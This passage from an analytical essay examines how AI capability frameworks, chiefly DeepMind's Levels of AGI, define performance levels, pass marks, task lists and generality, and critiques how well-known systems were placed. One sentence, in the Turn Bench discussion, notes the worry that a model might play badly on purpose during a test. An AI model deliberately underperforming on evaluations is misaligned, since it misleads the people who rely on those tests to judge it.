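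The framework also requires a given level of performance on only *most* tasks. If the ten skills were uncorrelated, about 1% of the group would be at or above the median in at least nine of them, and about 38% in at least six. So even among these unusually versatile people, the number who would count as Competent depends heavily on the pass mark. A broad benchmark would include far more than ten skills, and any given person would lack many of them completely.

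Competent AGI is therefore a higher standard than "as capable as a typical person", although even researchers at DeepMind have treated the two as the same. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes AGI as roughly as intelligent as a single human, meaning a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and equates this with Competent AGI. Legg and Dafoe helped write both that report and *Levels of AGI*. In the programming illustration, however, the median human can't program, so a system that only matched this person would be Emerging. *From AGI to ASI* does treat detailed questions about which tasks and which humans as beyond its scope, and refers readers to the earlier paper for them.

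They also remark that a system that only matched human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. In the 2023 table it would be an Expert AGI, two levels below ASI. Their remark makes sense because one person with expert skill in medicine, law, physics and everything else would be far more capable than anyone who has ever lived.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the rating is for. An employer who needs a translation wants to know how the system compares with translators, and doesn't care that those translators can't program. Someone who wants to know when machines will match a typical person in overall ability needs a different standard, because a system would reach that point before it qualified for Level 2.

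### The case for percentiles

The best argument for percentiles is that they put very different tasks on one scale. Translation may be scored by errors, chess by wins, and programming by the minutes it takes to fix a bug. Averaging these numbers makes no sense, and a test score of 83% means little without knowing how people do on the same test. A percentile requires only ranking the results from best to worst. It also helps people decide whether to give a task to a machine or to someone who knows how to do it.

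The levels are also wide enough to allow for some error. If one rater places a system at the 60th percentile and another at the 80th, both will still rate it Competent. Serious disagreements arise mainly when raters use different reference groups, and they are easier to resolve when raters publish who was in the group and what tools those people had.

A percentile ranking loses information. If skilled people all perform about equally well, a tiny improvement could take a system from the 50th percentile to the 90th, while in a field where people differ greatly, the same step might require years of research. A percentile also doesn't show how good the people are. If even skilled adults do little better than chance at some kind of forecast, a Competent forecasting system may be useless. And a system might give better medical advice than 90% of doctors on average but occasionally make a dangerous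 mistake that no doctor would make. These are good reasons to publish the raw results and the types of error alongside the level, but weaker reasons to give up percentiles, because raw results alone don't show how the system compares with people.

### Outperforming individuals or organizations

The 2023 table defines an ASI as a system that does a wide range of tasks better than any individual human. But people do much of their most difficult work in groups, so a system could be a better aerospace engineer than anyone alive and still be unable to design an airliner as well as a company with thousands of engineers.

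In *From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026, Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard by requiring an ASI to exceed the best that a large, well-coordinated group of human experts could achieve on virtually all tasks people care about. They chose this standard partly to avoid deciding what counts as one AI. A program can be copied along with its memories, so a single ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel. If such a system outperformed one person, it would be unclear whether each copy was more capable than the person or there were just more of them.

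To give a sense of the scale of artificial superintelligence (ASI), Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of experts (thousands in the report's closing summary) working together on a single problem for ten years. An ASI should reliably outperform this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts can use only the technology, textbooks and other products of human culture that were available in 2010. Without this restriction, Genewein and colleagues point out, the experts could first build an ASI and let it solve the problem, so humans could in theory always keep up.

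They also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI once it does as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. They decided against it because it could be a much higher standard, since people helped by other AI might be able to improve on an ASI's work for a long time. They also worried that readers would overlook that an ASI would still need people to direct it toward results people value.

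A system could therefore be an ASI by the 2023 definition and fall well short of the 2026 one. The 2023 definition is easier to test, at least where the best human performers are easy to find. Testing the 2026 definition directly would mean hiring ten thousand experts for a decade and denying them everything invented since 2010, which nobody can do. A rater could instead check whether a system that knew only what people knew in 2010 could match what a research field achieved by 2020. But today's models were trained on text about those achievements, so someone would have to train a new model without it. Still, the comparison with groups is more relevant for anyone who wants to know whether AI could outdo a major company or a whole field of science.

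### A continuum instead of levels

Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum with no sharp line between AGI and ASI, and require only that the two be far apart on it. Genewein's November 2026 essay for the DeepMind Institute, *What comes after AGI?*, begins with a section on this continuum. It describes the study of AI beyond AGI as moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research and questions of governance.

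The continuum is based on the Legg-Hutter score, a mathematical definition of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. Both also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* with 12 others. The score is an agent's average performance on every task that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler tasks. Each task consists of an environment that responds to the agent's actions and a rule for rewarding the agent. The agent doesn't know the rules in advance and has to learn them from what happens.

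The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is a task, and the sum runs over all computable tasks. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in the task. K(μ) is the task's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a task with a 20-bit description counts 32 times as much as one with a 25-bit description. An agent that can only play chess gets a low score because chess is one task among infinitely many. To get a high score, an agent has to do well in many kinds of environment it has never encountered.

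The score avoids most of the problems with percentiles because it isn't based on human performance. It needs no reference group or cut-off for skill, and it keeps rising after a system passes the best human. It also includes the rewards an agent collects or misses while it is still learning, so faster learning raises the score, whereas the levels don't measure learning speed.

But nobody can calculate the score, because it covers infinitely many tasks and no program can work out the length of the shortest description of every one. The agent with the highest possible score, AIXI, is also a mathematical ideal that real computers can only approximate. Genewein and colleagues therefore use the score to explain what a continuum of intelligence could mean, not to rate actual systems. They regard measuring general intelligence beyond the human level with a finite benchmark as an unsolved problem.

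The score doesn't entirely avoid the choice of tasks either. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the average over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for AI systems that must be useful in this one. They suggest the score could be restricted to tasks of current or future human interest. Someone would then have to choose the tasks, and a strict limit would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI. The weights also depend on the programming language used for the descriptions. Theorists often consider this unimportant, but it could matter in practice.

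It is still useful to think of performance as a continuum when reading the table. Nothing special happens to a system as it passes the 90th percentile, and Level 5 covers everything from a system slightly better than the best person to one that outperforms an entire research field. The difference between those two systems could have larger consequences than the difference between Competent and Expert. But comparing two systems today requires a test that people can take, and the levels at least allow that comparison on tasks people can do.

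## Measuring generality: which tasks and how many

A performance level applies to one task, so rating a general system also requires knowing how many tasks it can do at that level. Morris and colleagues' table has only two columns for this breadth: "narrow", for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general", for a wide range of non-physical tasks.

Rating a narrow system is fairly simple because the rater has only a few results. A general system may have hundreds of results at several levels, and the rater has to combine them into one overall level. In the framework, that level is the minimum performance the system reaches on most tasks. A Competent AGI may be Expert or even Superhuman on some tasks, for example by beating every human at chess, but this doesn't raise its overall level.

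Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks belong on the list, what share of them a system must pass, or whether some tasks, such as the metacognitive ones, are required. Two raters could therefore follow the framework faithfully and give the same system different levels.

### How many tasks are "most"?

The paper describes the share of tasks a system must pass in several ways, which amount to different rules. The definition of the levels requires a minimum performance on "most" tasks. When discussing testing, Morris and colleagues let a rater assume that a system has reached a level if it passes the "majority" of the benchmark at that level. A few sentences later, they expect the share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. They hesitate to set a specific rule, such as 90%.

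In ordinary English, "most" and "majority" mean more than half, while "a very high percentage" suggests something like 90% or more. A system that passes 60 of 100 tasks would earn the level under the first rule but fall far short under the second.

Suppose a benchmark has only ten tasks, and an imaginary system performs at the 99th, 97th, 95th, 92nd, 91st, 88th, 75th, 60th, 52nd and 30th percentiles of skilled adults on them. The rater sorts these results from highest to lowest and counts down as many tasks as the pass mark requires. The last result counted determines the level, because the system does at least that well on every task counted.

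| Pass mark | Tasks required | Last percentile counted | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 | 91 | Expert |
| More than half | 6 | 88 | Competent |
| 90% | 9 | 52 | Competent |
| 100% | 10 | 30 | Emerging |

The same ten results produce three different levels, depending on the pass mark. Raising the pass mark from "half" to "more than half" lowers the system's rating by a level, because its sixth-best result falls just short of the 90th percentile. Every pass mark from 60% to 90% makes it Competent, so raters could disagree quite a lot about the pass mark and still agree about this system. At 90%, though, the system would drop to Emerging if it slipped from the 52nd percentile to the 49th on one task.

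The pass mark matters because the results are uneven. If all ten lay between the 60th and 80th percentiles, the system would be Competent under every rule in the table. AI systems' results tend to vary much more than that, so the lack of a specified pass mark is a serious problem.

Morris and colleagues have good reason not to require a system to pass 100% of tasks. People are generally intelligent although no individual does consistently well at everything, so a system that fails some tasks can still matter a great deal. Requiring 100% would also let a single badly written task keep every system from qualifying. But a bare majority seems too low, since a system could fail 49 tasks out of 100 and still count as Competent AGI. A threshold near 90% fits both their stated expectation and the ordinary meaning of "general", though the exact figure would still be a convention.

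### Which tasks belong on the list

Even with an agreed pass mark, a system's rating could depend on how a benchmark's designer divides abilities into tasks. Suppose the imaginary system's weakest task is reading diagrams, and another designer replaces it with five tasks: reading maps, floor plans, graphs, circuit diagrams and assembly instructions. The system is at the 30th percentile on each. It is now at or above the median on nine of 14 tasks, or 64%. Although its abilities haven't changed, its rating falls from Competent to Emerging if the pass mark is 90%, or from Expert to Competent if the pass mark is 50%.

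Morris and colleagues suggest that the list broadly cover language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, social abilities, learning and creativity. They would borrow from existing AI benchmarks and psychological tests, but want researchers to check first that a test designed for people is suitable for machines. Repeating a string of digits, for instance, is a useful test of a person's memory but much less useful for rating a program that can store the digits exactly.

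A designer could reduce the effect of splitting tasks by sorting them into areas and giving each area the same weight. The five diagram tasks together would then count no more than the original one. But someone would have to choose the areas, and a rater could also change a system's level by splitting or merging them.

#### Whether metacognitive tasks are compulsory

Morris and colleagues describe metacognitive abilities as "key prerequisites" for generality in their principles, but leave open whether a system must pass metacognitive tasks. The two statements are compatible if every benchmark must include such tasks but a system needn't pass all of them, though that is a weak meaning of "prerequisite". If the imaginary system's result at the 30th percentile were for learning a new skill, a 90% pass mark would make the system Competent when learning is optional but Emerging when it is compulsory.

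The best argument for making learning compulsory is that a benchmark is only a sample. Raters want to conclude that the system can also handle tasks that nobody tested, and this is much more plausible if it can learn. Knowing when to ask for help also matters, because it limits the damage when the system meets a task it can't do. But a system trained on nearly everything its users need could be very useful without learning much afterwards, and a compulsory task gives whoever designs it a veto over every rating. Learning and asking for help could reasonably be compulsory, with the other tasks counting only towards the pass mark, provided that testers measure both abilities in several ways.

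Morris and colleagues also mention theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want or believe. Some researchers class it as metacognition and others as social cognition, so a rule requiring all metacognitive tasks would need to define which tasks count as metacognitive.

Knowing when to ask for help depends on calibration. A system is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The simplest test is to ask the system how confident it is, but it may report sensible numbers and then ignore them when it acts. zxsimon, in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, considers letting the system bet instead. Suppose a right answer wins $1, a wrong answer loses $3 and declining to answer costs nothing. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected gain from answering is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), so a system that tries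 to maximize its winnings should answer only when its confidence exceeds 75%. Testers can vary the stakes to find out when it starts declining to answer, and compare this with how often it is right.

### A benchmark that keeps growing

Nobody can list everything that a sufficiently general system might do. Morris and colleagues therefore propose a "living benchmark" that includes a procedure for generating and agreeing on new tasks. A rating would always be provisional, because a system that passes today's tasks might fail tasks added later.

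According to Morris and colleagues, critics need only find tasks that people can typically do and a system can't do adequately to show that the system is not an AGI at some level. For a rating to be supported, the system has to pass most of the benchmark, including new tasks that testers add. It could still fail a task that nobody has tried, but they argue that the remaining failures would eventually be too specialized or unusual to matter in practice.

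These two rules can conflict. Suppose a system passes 95 tasks out of 100 and the pass mark is 90%. If its five failures are on things that people can typically do, it seems not to be an AGI at that level under the rule for refuting a rating, but it is one under the pass mark. A sensible fix is to treat each failure critics find as a candidate for the benchmark, and to lower the rating only when the system's share of passes drops below the pass mark. In this example, the rating would drop only after testers added six tasks that the system fails, leaving it with 95 passes out of 106, or 89.6%.

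The phrase "people can typically do" creates another mismatch. Systems are compared with skilled adults, so failing to interpret an electrocardiogram would count against a system. But it would not refute the system's rating, because few people can interpret one. Refutations would tend to come from easy tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture.

Critics could eventually lower any system's rating by adding only tasks it fails, and a developer could inflate the rating by proposing only tasks it passes. Testers should therefore accept or reject each task before they see any system's result on it, and ideally they would draw tasks at random. If a system passed 100 tasks drawn at random from a large pool, a rater could be 95% confident that it can do at least 97% of the pool. But no such pool exists for all cognitive tasks, so the benchmark can only support conclusions about the kinds of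 task its designers think of.

DeepMind has launched a test that works somewhat like this, although it measures reliability, not AGI levels. Kelly (2026) announced it on 24 November in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. It has 544 simple prompts, most of them private. One asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Until 15 December, the public can submit everyday questions that leading models still get wrong, and the organizers expect winning entries to influence later versions.

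The exam also shows why raters need to define a pass on a single task. Its prompts come in groups of four variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.6% on the main measure, which requires a model to solve all four variants of a task across repeated attempts. With a pass mark of 90%, the choice between these measures could change a model's rating. Rojas points out that small error rates add up over a long job. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and the errors are independent, a job with 23 steps fails slightly more often than it succeeds.

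### Systems between narrow and general

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) consider the DeepMind table a valuable starting point but object that generality comes in degrees. They think that forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how narrow or general it is. A specialized system is unlikely to cause problems across many sectors at once, while a more general one may need rules that cover several sectors. They propose five grades of generality, above a zero grade for systems that can't do any task, and give examples for the first three.

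| Grade of generality | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 Single speciality | one specific task | AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go |
| G.2 Task domain mastery | a set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 Multiple task domain mastery | tasks in several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 Majority task domain mastery | most domains of human cognitive tasks | |
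| G.5 Fully general | every human cognitive task in all domains | |

The objection is right about the concept of generality. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower, and they refer to reaching "a given level of generality", although their table has only two columns, narrow and general. AlphaGo and a self-driving car would both go in the narrow column, even though the car has to plan routes, avoid obstacles and follow traffic rules.

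But the five grades would be harder to apply. Raters would have four boundaries to argue about instead of one, and the table, with its six performance rows, would grow from 12 cells to 30. To place a system in G.4, a rater would still need a list of domains, a meaning for "majority" and a standard for mastery, so the extra grades would bring back the pass-mark problem. They also don't necessarily separate the systems that people want to compare. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same grade for generality, although they rate Claude higher on autonomy, on its influence over its surroundings and on the complexity of the goals it can pursue.

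The two-column table is least helpful for a system that does a moderate number of unrelated things. Suppose a system handles contracts, tax returns and translation at an Expert level but is poor at everything else. A rater could call it an Expert narrow system for those tasks or an Emerging general one. Both descriptions would be correct, but either one alone would mislead a reader.

A system's breadth also depends on the standard of performance, which makes it hard to capture in a single grade. The imaginary system with ten results does all ten tasks at the Emerging level or better, nine at Competent or better, five at Expert or better and one at Exceptional. Publishing these four numbers would show degrees of generality without adding columns, and readers could apply whatever pass mark they thought right. Morris and colleagues similarly recommend that developers describe a model's mixture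 of performance levels in its documentation. The single level would then serve as a summary.

### Ten abilities and a total score

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, including Gary Marcus, tried to supply the missing list of tasks. They based *A Definition of AGI* on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. The psychologists looked for groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together, and took each group as evidence of a distinct ability.

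Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted tests of ten such abilities for AI, gave each ability 10% of the total score, and defined AGI as a score of 100%. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) scored very unevenly across the abilities.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
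| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but neither model could store new information over the long term. The total score hides this gap because points for one ability make up for missing points in another. *A Definition of AGI* warns that a system could score 90% and still be severely limited by a form of amnesia, so it recommends publishing all ten scores. It compares a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its performance however good the others are.

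A minimum rule like that of Morris and colleagues handles such gaps better than a total, but only if the pass mark is strict. With a pass mark of 90% and ten equally weighted abilities, a system could pass while failing completely at storing memories. *A Definition of AGI* avoids this at the top of its scale, since a system can reach 100% only with full marks for every ability.

The total also depends on how the abilities are divided. Long-term memory accounts for two of the ten, storage and retrieval. If a rater merged these and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 61% and GPT-4's from 27% to 28%. The authors accept that other weights could be reasonable and say they chose equal weights to prioritize breadth.

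Testing abilities directly can expose weaknesses that everyday tasks may not reveal. A model that can't store new memories may compensate with a huge context window (the amount of text it can process at once), rereading a whole conversation or a large body of code every time it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they fail when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. A rater who judges capabilities rather than processes has no reason to penalize a workaround that succeeds. The two approaches should agree as long as the benchmark includes tasks that last long enough for the context-window workaround to fail.

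The score can't serve as the benchmark that Levels of AGI lacks. It compares systems with a description of a well-educated adult rather than a measured group of people, so it produces no percentiles. It also relies on task descriptions rather than a fixed test, so people can grade a system by hand using the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to train for particular questions, but different graders may give the same system different scores.

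### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

DeepMind published its own proposal in March 2026, in which Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks, including the one by Hendrycks and his co-authors, don't cover the full breadth of human thinking and lack solid comparisons with people. Their list also has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to combine several of these.

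They propose testing in three stages:

1. Testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, focus on particular abilities, and vary in difficulty and format. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same instructions and tools.
3. Testers calculate what percentage of the people the system outperforms in each faculty. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

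For the second stage, Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to a US high-school diploma), rather than the skilled adults of the 2023 framework. They want the sample to capture the range of human ability, but only among people whose knowledge has had time to develop through schooling. The announcement by Burnell and Kelly mentions the representative sample but not the education requirement.

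Including unskilled people in the sample changes what a percentile means. The effect is small for common abilities, such as recognizing objects, and large for specialized ones. The DeepMind list includes understanding and writing computer code, and a system at the median of the new sample might be unable to program. The 50th percentile in a cognitive profile is therefore not the same as Level 2, and a rater can't copy the result from one framework to the other.

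With the new baseline, testers no longer need to decide who counts as skilled at each task. Because the same people take all the tests, researchers can also see how each person performs across the ten faculties. The baseline also helps researchers get closer to answering when machines will match a typical person. But the education requirement excludes many of the world's adults, so the sample's median score is probably somewhat higher than that of adults in general.

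#### What a profile implies

Burnell and colleagues interpret a system above the median in all ten faculties as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true for each faculty separately but not for all ten together, because someone who does worse than the system in nine faculties may beat it in the tenth. As in the earlier calculation for ten moderately correlated skills, a system exactly at the median in every faculty might match or beat only 1 person in 11 on all ten.

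This problem almost disappears at the 99th percentile. At most 1% of the sample can beat the system in any one faculty, so at most 10% can beat it in at least one of the ten. Burnell and colleagues still advise caution, because even a representative sample is unlikely to contain the full range of human ability.

They don't turn profiles into levels, so they don't need an official pass mark. But they say that lagging behind people in even one faculty would show that a system can't match the generality of human intelligence. This standard is stricter than "most". If the ten results in the earlier illustration were for faculties, the one at the 30th percentile would rule out humanlike generality.

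The pass-mark problem also arises within each faculty. To get one score for perception, testers have to combine results on tasks such as recognizing objects, counting them and understanding speech. If they take an average, excellent speech recognition could hide an inability to count. Burnell and colleagues leave the method open, but suggest that a statistical model that accounts for each task's difficulty might be more informative than adding up the results. They also want testers to report how uncertain each score is, because a task may not isolate the faculty it is meant to measure, and the same system can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

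The link between the ten faculties and ordinary work is still mostly hypothetical. A system that can't plan would probably struggle with long projects, but Burnell and colleagues say researchers still need to demonstrate such links. Until then, a profile can show where a system is weaker than people, but not how much that weakness matters in a particular job.

#### The contest for new tests

Much of the list lacked good tests, especially learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. DeepMind therefore held a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, from 17 March to 16 April 2026. Burnell and Kelly invited people to design tests for these four faculties and executive functions. The $200,000 in prize money was split into $10,000 for each of the two best entries in each of the five tracks and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. They promised results for 1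 June.

zxsimon and a teammate won a prize in the executive functions track with Turn Bench, a collection of simple games played in turns. In one group of games, the player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. The goal changes partway through, so the player may have to abandon a plan. In one game, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku spent five days of game time on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It described this as a critical mistake, wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

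In another group of games, two teams of three creatures fight under hidden rules about which creature is strong against which. One model, Qwen3-30B, found an ideal matchup on its third turn but kept testing its other creatures until around turn 13. By then the game had reversed the rules, and the model failed to look for a new matchup. Such failures are more useful to developers than a low total score because they suggest what went wrong.

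*AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, repeats a complaint that one of the contest's overall winners was "blatant AI slop". This is weak evidence about a single entry, and a test written by AI could still be a good one.

zxsimon's doubts about Turn Bench are more informative. A model's score depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on its ability, and the model might play badly on purpose. There is also little evidence that doing well in such games predicts success at real work, whereas psychologists have spent decades comparing people's test scores with their careers. zxsimon thinks a good test should either closely resemble the work in question or give stable results when the wording and setting change, and admits that Turn Bench does neither. The comparison with people is also thin, since zxsimon mentions five human players, all of whom found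 the games fairly trivial, and DeepMind's protocol calls for a large representative sample to calculate a percentile.

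## Placing the systems of 2023, cell by cell

Morris and colleagues had no benchmark of the kind their levels require, so they placed well-known systems in the table by judgment. They called the placements approximate. These are their examples, with Level 4 under its current name:

| Performance level | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | calculator software; compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions | Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay |
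| 1. Emerging | SHRDLU, a 1971 program that obeyed typed commands about toy blocks; other simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT; Bard; Llama 2; Gemini |
| 2. Competent | the voice assistants Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant; IBM's Watson; Jigsaw's detectors of abusive comments; PaLI, which answers questions about pictures; the best language models, at some tasks | none |
| 3. Expert | the grammar checker Grammarly; the image generators DALL-E 2 and Imagen | none |
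| 4. Exceptional | Deep Blue (chess); AlphaGo (Go) | none |
| 5. Superhuman | AlphaFold (protein structures); AlphaZero (chess, shogi and Go); Stockfish (chess) | none |

Every general cell above Emerging is empty. The narrow column has examples at every level, so it is the better place to check whether the placements follow from the definitions.

Level 0 is for systems that aren't AI, and it is the only row not based on performance. A calculator is there even though it multiplies better than anyone alive and *AGI Progress Report* describes its ability as superhuman. Mechanical Turk is there too, although the people who work through it could do many cognitive tasks well. Deciding what counts as AI means looking at how a system works, which raters are supposed to ignore under the framework's first principle. The line between AI and non-AI can also be hard to draw. Stockfish is five rows above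 the calculator, but its 2016 version also followed rules that people had written, combining a very fast search with features of the board that human experts had picked out by hand.

### Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Games provide the firmest evidence in the table because every game has a result, but the chess and Go programs are hard to reconcile with the definitions.

Morris and colleagues put IBM's Deep Blue at Level 4, although it beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Level 5 requires a system to outperform every human, and if the champion is the best player in the world, beating him is about the best evidence possible. Two possible defenses of the Level 4 rating are that a single match is a small sample and that the best player of 1997 may have been weaker than the best player of 2023. But an earlier DeepMind paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a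 General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), said that chess programs had reached a "superhuman level". "Superhuman" is the framework's label for Level 5, and the two works the paper cited for this claim were both about Deep Blue.

AlphaGo is also at Level 4, but whether it belongs there depends on the version. Level 4 seems right for the one that played Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players, in March 2016. It won four games to one, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*. A player evenly matched with Lee would do at least that well about 19% of the time, so the match alone doesn't prove that AlphaGo was better than Lee, let alone better than everyone.

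An updated version of AlphaGo, called Master, played a series of unofficial online games against leading professionals, including the world champion Ke Jie. Fortune (2017) reported its record as 60 wins and no losses. A player with a 95% chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row less than 5% of the time, so Master's chance of winning each game against these opponents was probably higher than 95%. Scientific American reported that it beat Ke Jie again in May 2017.

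Elo ratings measure relative playing strength. Google DeepMind (2017) published ratings of about 3,700 for the version that beat Lee and about 4,800 for Master. If *d* is the difference between two players' ratings, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). The difference of 1,100 points gives Master an expected score of 99.8% against the earlier version. Master therefore meets the table's definition of Level 5.

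AlphaZero is at Level 5, although Silver and colleagues reported no games between it and a human. The program began with random moves and knew only the rules. It improved by playing against itself, training a neural network to predict good moves and the likely winner. Silver and colleagues then tested it in 100-game matches against a strong program for each game:

| Game | AlphaZero's opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
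|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | 0 | 40 |

There is therefore a good argument that AlphaZero is superhuman, since it beat these programs and they were better than people. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero had won all 100 games against the AlphaGo that defeated Lee. EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, describes Stockfish and AlphaZero as so strong at chess that they could only reasonably compete against each other.

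The matches don't support putting AlphaZero a level above AlphaGo as a whole. Silver and colleagues didn't test it against Master, or against the final AlphaGo Zero, which had trained for 40 days and overtaken Master. A more recent textbook, *Learning to Play* (2026), describes AlphaZero as slightly stronger than AlphaGo Zero. But a small difference between two programs that both beat every human doesn't affect their level, since the levels compare systems only with people. Stockfish, for example, shares Level 5 with AlphaZero although it won none of their 100 games.

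AlphaZero belongs in the Narrow column, even though *Learning to Play* credits it with being the first program to show that one method could be both "general *and* strong". Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for all three games but trained a separate copy for each, so the copy that had mastered chess couldn't play Go. Even a single copy that played all three would be narrow in the framework's sense, because three board games are a clearly scoped set of tasks.

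### AlphaFold and tasks that people hardly do

Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold Superhuman because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists. Few people would dispute that, but it isn't clear how the scientists in this comparison are supposed to do the task. Hardly anyone can work out a protein's structure by looking at its sequence, so AlphaFold would easily beat unaided people. Scientists determine structures with laboratory experiments or predict them with software, and comparing AlphaFold with scientists who use software would mostly compare programs.

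In a later DeepMind paper, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) measure a model's performance in standard deviations from the human average (a standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary). They point out that the result can become infinite when people can't do the task at all. If everyone scores zero, the average and standard deviation are both zero, so any success by the model means dividing by zero.

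They suggest capping the result, for example at three standard deviations. This keeps the numbers manageable, but a poor program and an excellent one could then receive the same score, just as both could be at Level 5. The useful evidence about AlphaFold is how closely its predictions match structures measured in the laboratory.

### DALL-E 2 and the wrong reference group

Morris and colleagues explain the placement of only one narrow system at length, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. They estimate that it is Expert because it produces better images than most people can draw. They don't rate it higher because it made mistakes such as drawing hands with the wrong number of fingers and signs with illegible text.

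Expert means the 90th percentile of *skilled* adults, and most people are not skilled at drawing. A system can therefore draw better than most people and still be at Level 1, as in the earlier example of the programmers. DALL-E 2 may have deserved a higher rating, since its pictures were often more polished than those of many amateur artists, but drawing better than most people doesn't establish that.

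Even with the right group, the level would depend on the task. An illustrator can draw four particular people around a table with a legible menu, the kind of picture DALL-E 2 tended to get wrong, but few illustrators could compete with it at producing an attractive landscape in one minute. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure response speed as well as quality, which would help here. They also warn that judgments of creative quality are highly subjective. A reasonable test would give illustrators and the system the same commissions and have judges rank the pictures without knowing who or what made them.

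Morris and colleagues add that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because most users struggled to write prompts that brought out its best work. They cite user studies and marketplaces such as PromptBase, where skilled prompt writers sold their prompts. This is good evidence that prompting was difficult, but it doesn't show that ordinary users' results were as good as the median illustrator's work, which is what Competent means. The Competent rating is therefore a guess, for the same reason as the higher one.

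### Siri, Alexa and Watson

Morris and colleagues place the voice assistants Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant at Competent, without specifying the task. These assistants recognize speech, set timers, play music and answer questions, and each task would need a different reference group. A rater could compare their transcription with that of professional typists, and their answers with those of reference librarians. An assistant might do well against the typists and badly against the librarians. Setting a timer is too easy to distinguish skilled people from one another, so a percentile for that task would mean little.

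The narrow column allows a *set* of tasks, so an assistant can belong there even though it does several things. But the rater then has to combine several results into one level, as for a general system. The most charitable reading is that "Competent" here means "good enough for everyday use", which is useful to know about a product but differs from the table's definition.

Watson raises the same question more sharply. In 2011 it beat two former champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, according to EBSCO. Competent looks far too low a rating for that task, because quiz champions are well above the median skilled quiz player. IBM later used the name Watson for a range of commercial products, and the entry may refer to those. If so, two raters could agree on what each Watson system did and still give Watson very different levels.

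### Self-driving cars

Morris and colleagues also rate a car with full Level 5 driving automation, which did not yet exist. In the January 2024 version of the paper, they thought it would likely be Superhuman, which is Level 5 on their own performance scale. They conceded in a footnote that performance Level 4 was arguable, but suggested that the public might not accept such cars as safe until they drove better than any human. In the September 2025 version, they rate the car's performance as Level 4 or 5.

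The wider range is an improvement because the footnote's reason is about public acceptance, not how well the car drives, and the framework's principle of potential over deployment excludes such social hurdles from a rating. Even a Level 4 rating is generous by the definition alone, since a car with full Level 5 automation that drove only as well as the median licensed driver would be Competent.

### How much the anomalies matter

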